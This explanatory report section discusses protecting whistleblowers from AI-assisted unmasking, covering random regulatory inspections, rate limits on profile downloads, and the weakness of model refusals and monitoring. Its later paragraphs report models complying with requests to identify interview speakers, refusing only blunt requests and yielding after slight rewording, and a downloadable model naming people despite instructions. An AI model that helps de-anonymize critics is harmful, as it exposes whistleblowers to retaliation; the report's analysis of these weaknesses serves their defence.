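A regulator could also add noise to its own actions by inspecting labs at random as well as in response to complaints. An inspection that found the failed test would then not prove that anyone had reported it. This follows from Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument, but the field experiment tested noise only in surveys. Random inspections cost money, and they protect a whistleblower only if they are common enough to be unremarkable. A regulator that receives an urgent warning may also be unable to wait until an inspection would look random.

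### What platforms and AI companies could add

Neither rewriting text nor adding noise to reports helps people who have already published years of posts. They depend on the limits on bulk downloads that Lermen and colleagues recommend, and on AI companies to train their models to refuse de-anonymization requests and to monitor their services for misuse.

If a site limited each visitor to 1,000 profiles a day, one visitor would need 89 days to copy the 89,000 accounts in the Hacker News test, but could still read everything one critic has posted in minutes. Stronger protection would mean hiding the posts, which the researchers point out are what make online communities worthwhile.

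They also doubt that refusals and monitoring would work, since each step of their method looks harmless. Later evidence supports them on refusals. In the tests of AURA and its rivals, each of the three models received 954 rewritten interviews with a request to identify the speaker, and none refused. Zhang and Zhang found that models typically rejected only blunt requests to unmask an author and often complied after slight rewording.

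Models differ greatly in how well they follow a direct instruction not to identify anyone. Wen and Li gave this instruction to 12 model set-ups. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody in 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, named somebody in 139. Better safeguards in commercial models would therefore do little against a retaliator who switches to a downloadable one.

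Monitoring also puts whistleblowers at risk. To detect a manager trying to unmask a critic, an AI company has to keep and examine its customers' conversations, which may include an insider's draft complaint. Deleting conversations after a few days would protect the insider but would also destroy evidence that the manager had asked who wrote the complaint.
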